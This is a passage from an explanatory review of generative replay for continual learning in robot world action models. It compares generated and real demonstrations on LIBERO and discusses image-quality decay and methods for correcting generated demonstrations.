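| Generated demonstrations | 65.5% | 40.8% | 76.9% |
| The old model's runs in the simulator | 95.2% | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Real demonstrations | 93.4% | 92.4% | 87.8% |

Generated demonstrations helped a great deal, but much less than real ones on the object and goal tasks. On the layout tasks, REGEN started from the old tasks' object arrangements, so it had some information about the old data.

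The simulator runs also come from the old model's behaviour, but the simulator supplies accurate images. On objects and layouts, these runs did about as well as real demonstrations, so the old model's actions were good enough to learn from. Most of REGEN's shortfall there therefore came from its generated images and the actions the old model chose in response to them.

Those images get worse as a demonstration gets longer, because each prediction builds on earlier errors. Govind and colleagues measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when generated images are closer to real ones. It was 18.4 decibels for demonstrations of 200 steps, 19.5 for 150 steps and 20.3 when generation stopped at predicted success. The 200-step demonstrations therefore had about 1.5 times the squared pixel error of those that stopped at predicted success. Image quality also fell with every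 new task, while forgetting increased. Some of the blur may come from using a single denoising step for images, compared with five for actions.

The actions can be wrong even when the images look right. After the first new task, 83% of generated demonstrations appeared to succeed, but the robot completed the task only 42% of the time when it executed the generated actions in the simulator. Training on faithful samples from the model's distribution can therefore still teach the robot movements that fail.

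In a three-task test on a real robot arm, REGEN reduced the share of earlier performance lost from 96.3% to 60.5%. The test had only ten trials per task and no comparison with real demonstrations.

### Correcting the generated demonstrations

In October 2026, Fang, Liu and colleagues nearly closed the gap on LIBERO with a different world action model (*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*). The model generates a whole demonstration, including the first image, from the instruction alone. It can't detect when the task is complete, so the generated robot goes on to pick the object up again or move about aimlessly. A separate vision-language model finds the point of completion and cuts off the rest.

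A second check compares the robot's movement in the generated video with the movement that the generated actions would cause. This requires simulating only the robot, not the objects around it. The method generates 40 demonstrations per task and keeps the 20 in which the two movements agree best.

Averaged over four groups of ten tasks, final success was 12.5% without replay, 70.4% with uncorrected demonstrations, 92.7% with corrected ones and 94.6% with real ones. On the layout tasks, success was 94.0% with both corrections, 80.8% without the movement check and 70.8% without the cuts. The gap between corrected and real demonstrations was 5.2 points on the group with the longest tasks and at most 1.8 on the others. The robot's release positions also differed more from the real demonstrations than its grasp positions did, as one would expect if errors build up over time.

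With one demonstration per old task, generated replay outperformed real replay, 79.2% to 69.6%. Fang and colleagues suggest that a generated demonstration shows the model's typical behaviour, while a single real one may be unusual. With more demonstrations, the real ones cover more of the variation, and real replay does slightly better.

Fang and colleagues also examined what the model forgets without replay. After one new task, its success at choosing actions from real images fell to 8% of the original level, while its video prediction score fell to 78%. They conclude that forgetting mainly affects actions, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the video score is in decibels. A fall from 25 to 19.5 decibels leaves 78% of the score but makes the squared error about 3.5 times as large. Still, a convincing video is poor evidence that the robot can perform the task.

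The method avoids repeated copying because it stores each task's first demonstrations for all later stages. Its corrections also use information from outside the model: the robot's exact geometry, a motion tracker, the vision-language model and one example per task in which a person marked the end.
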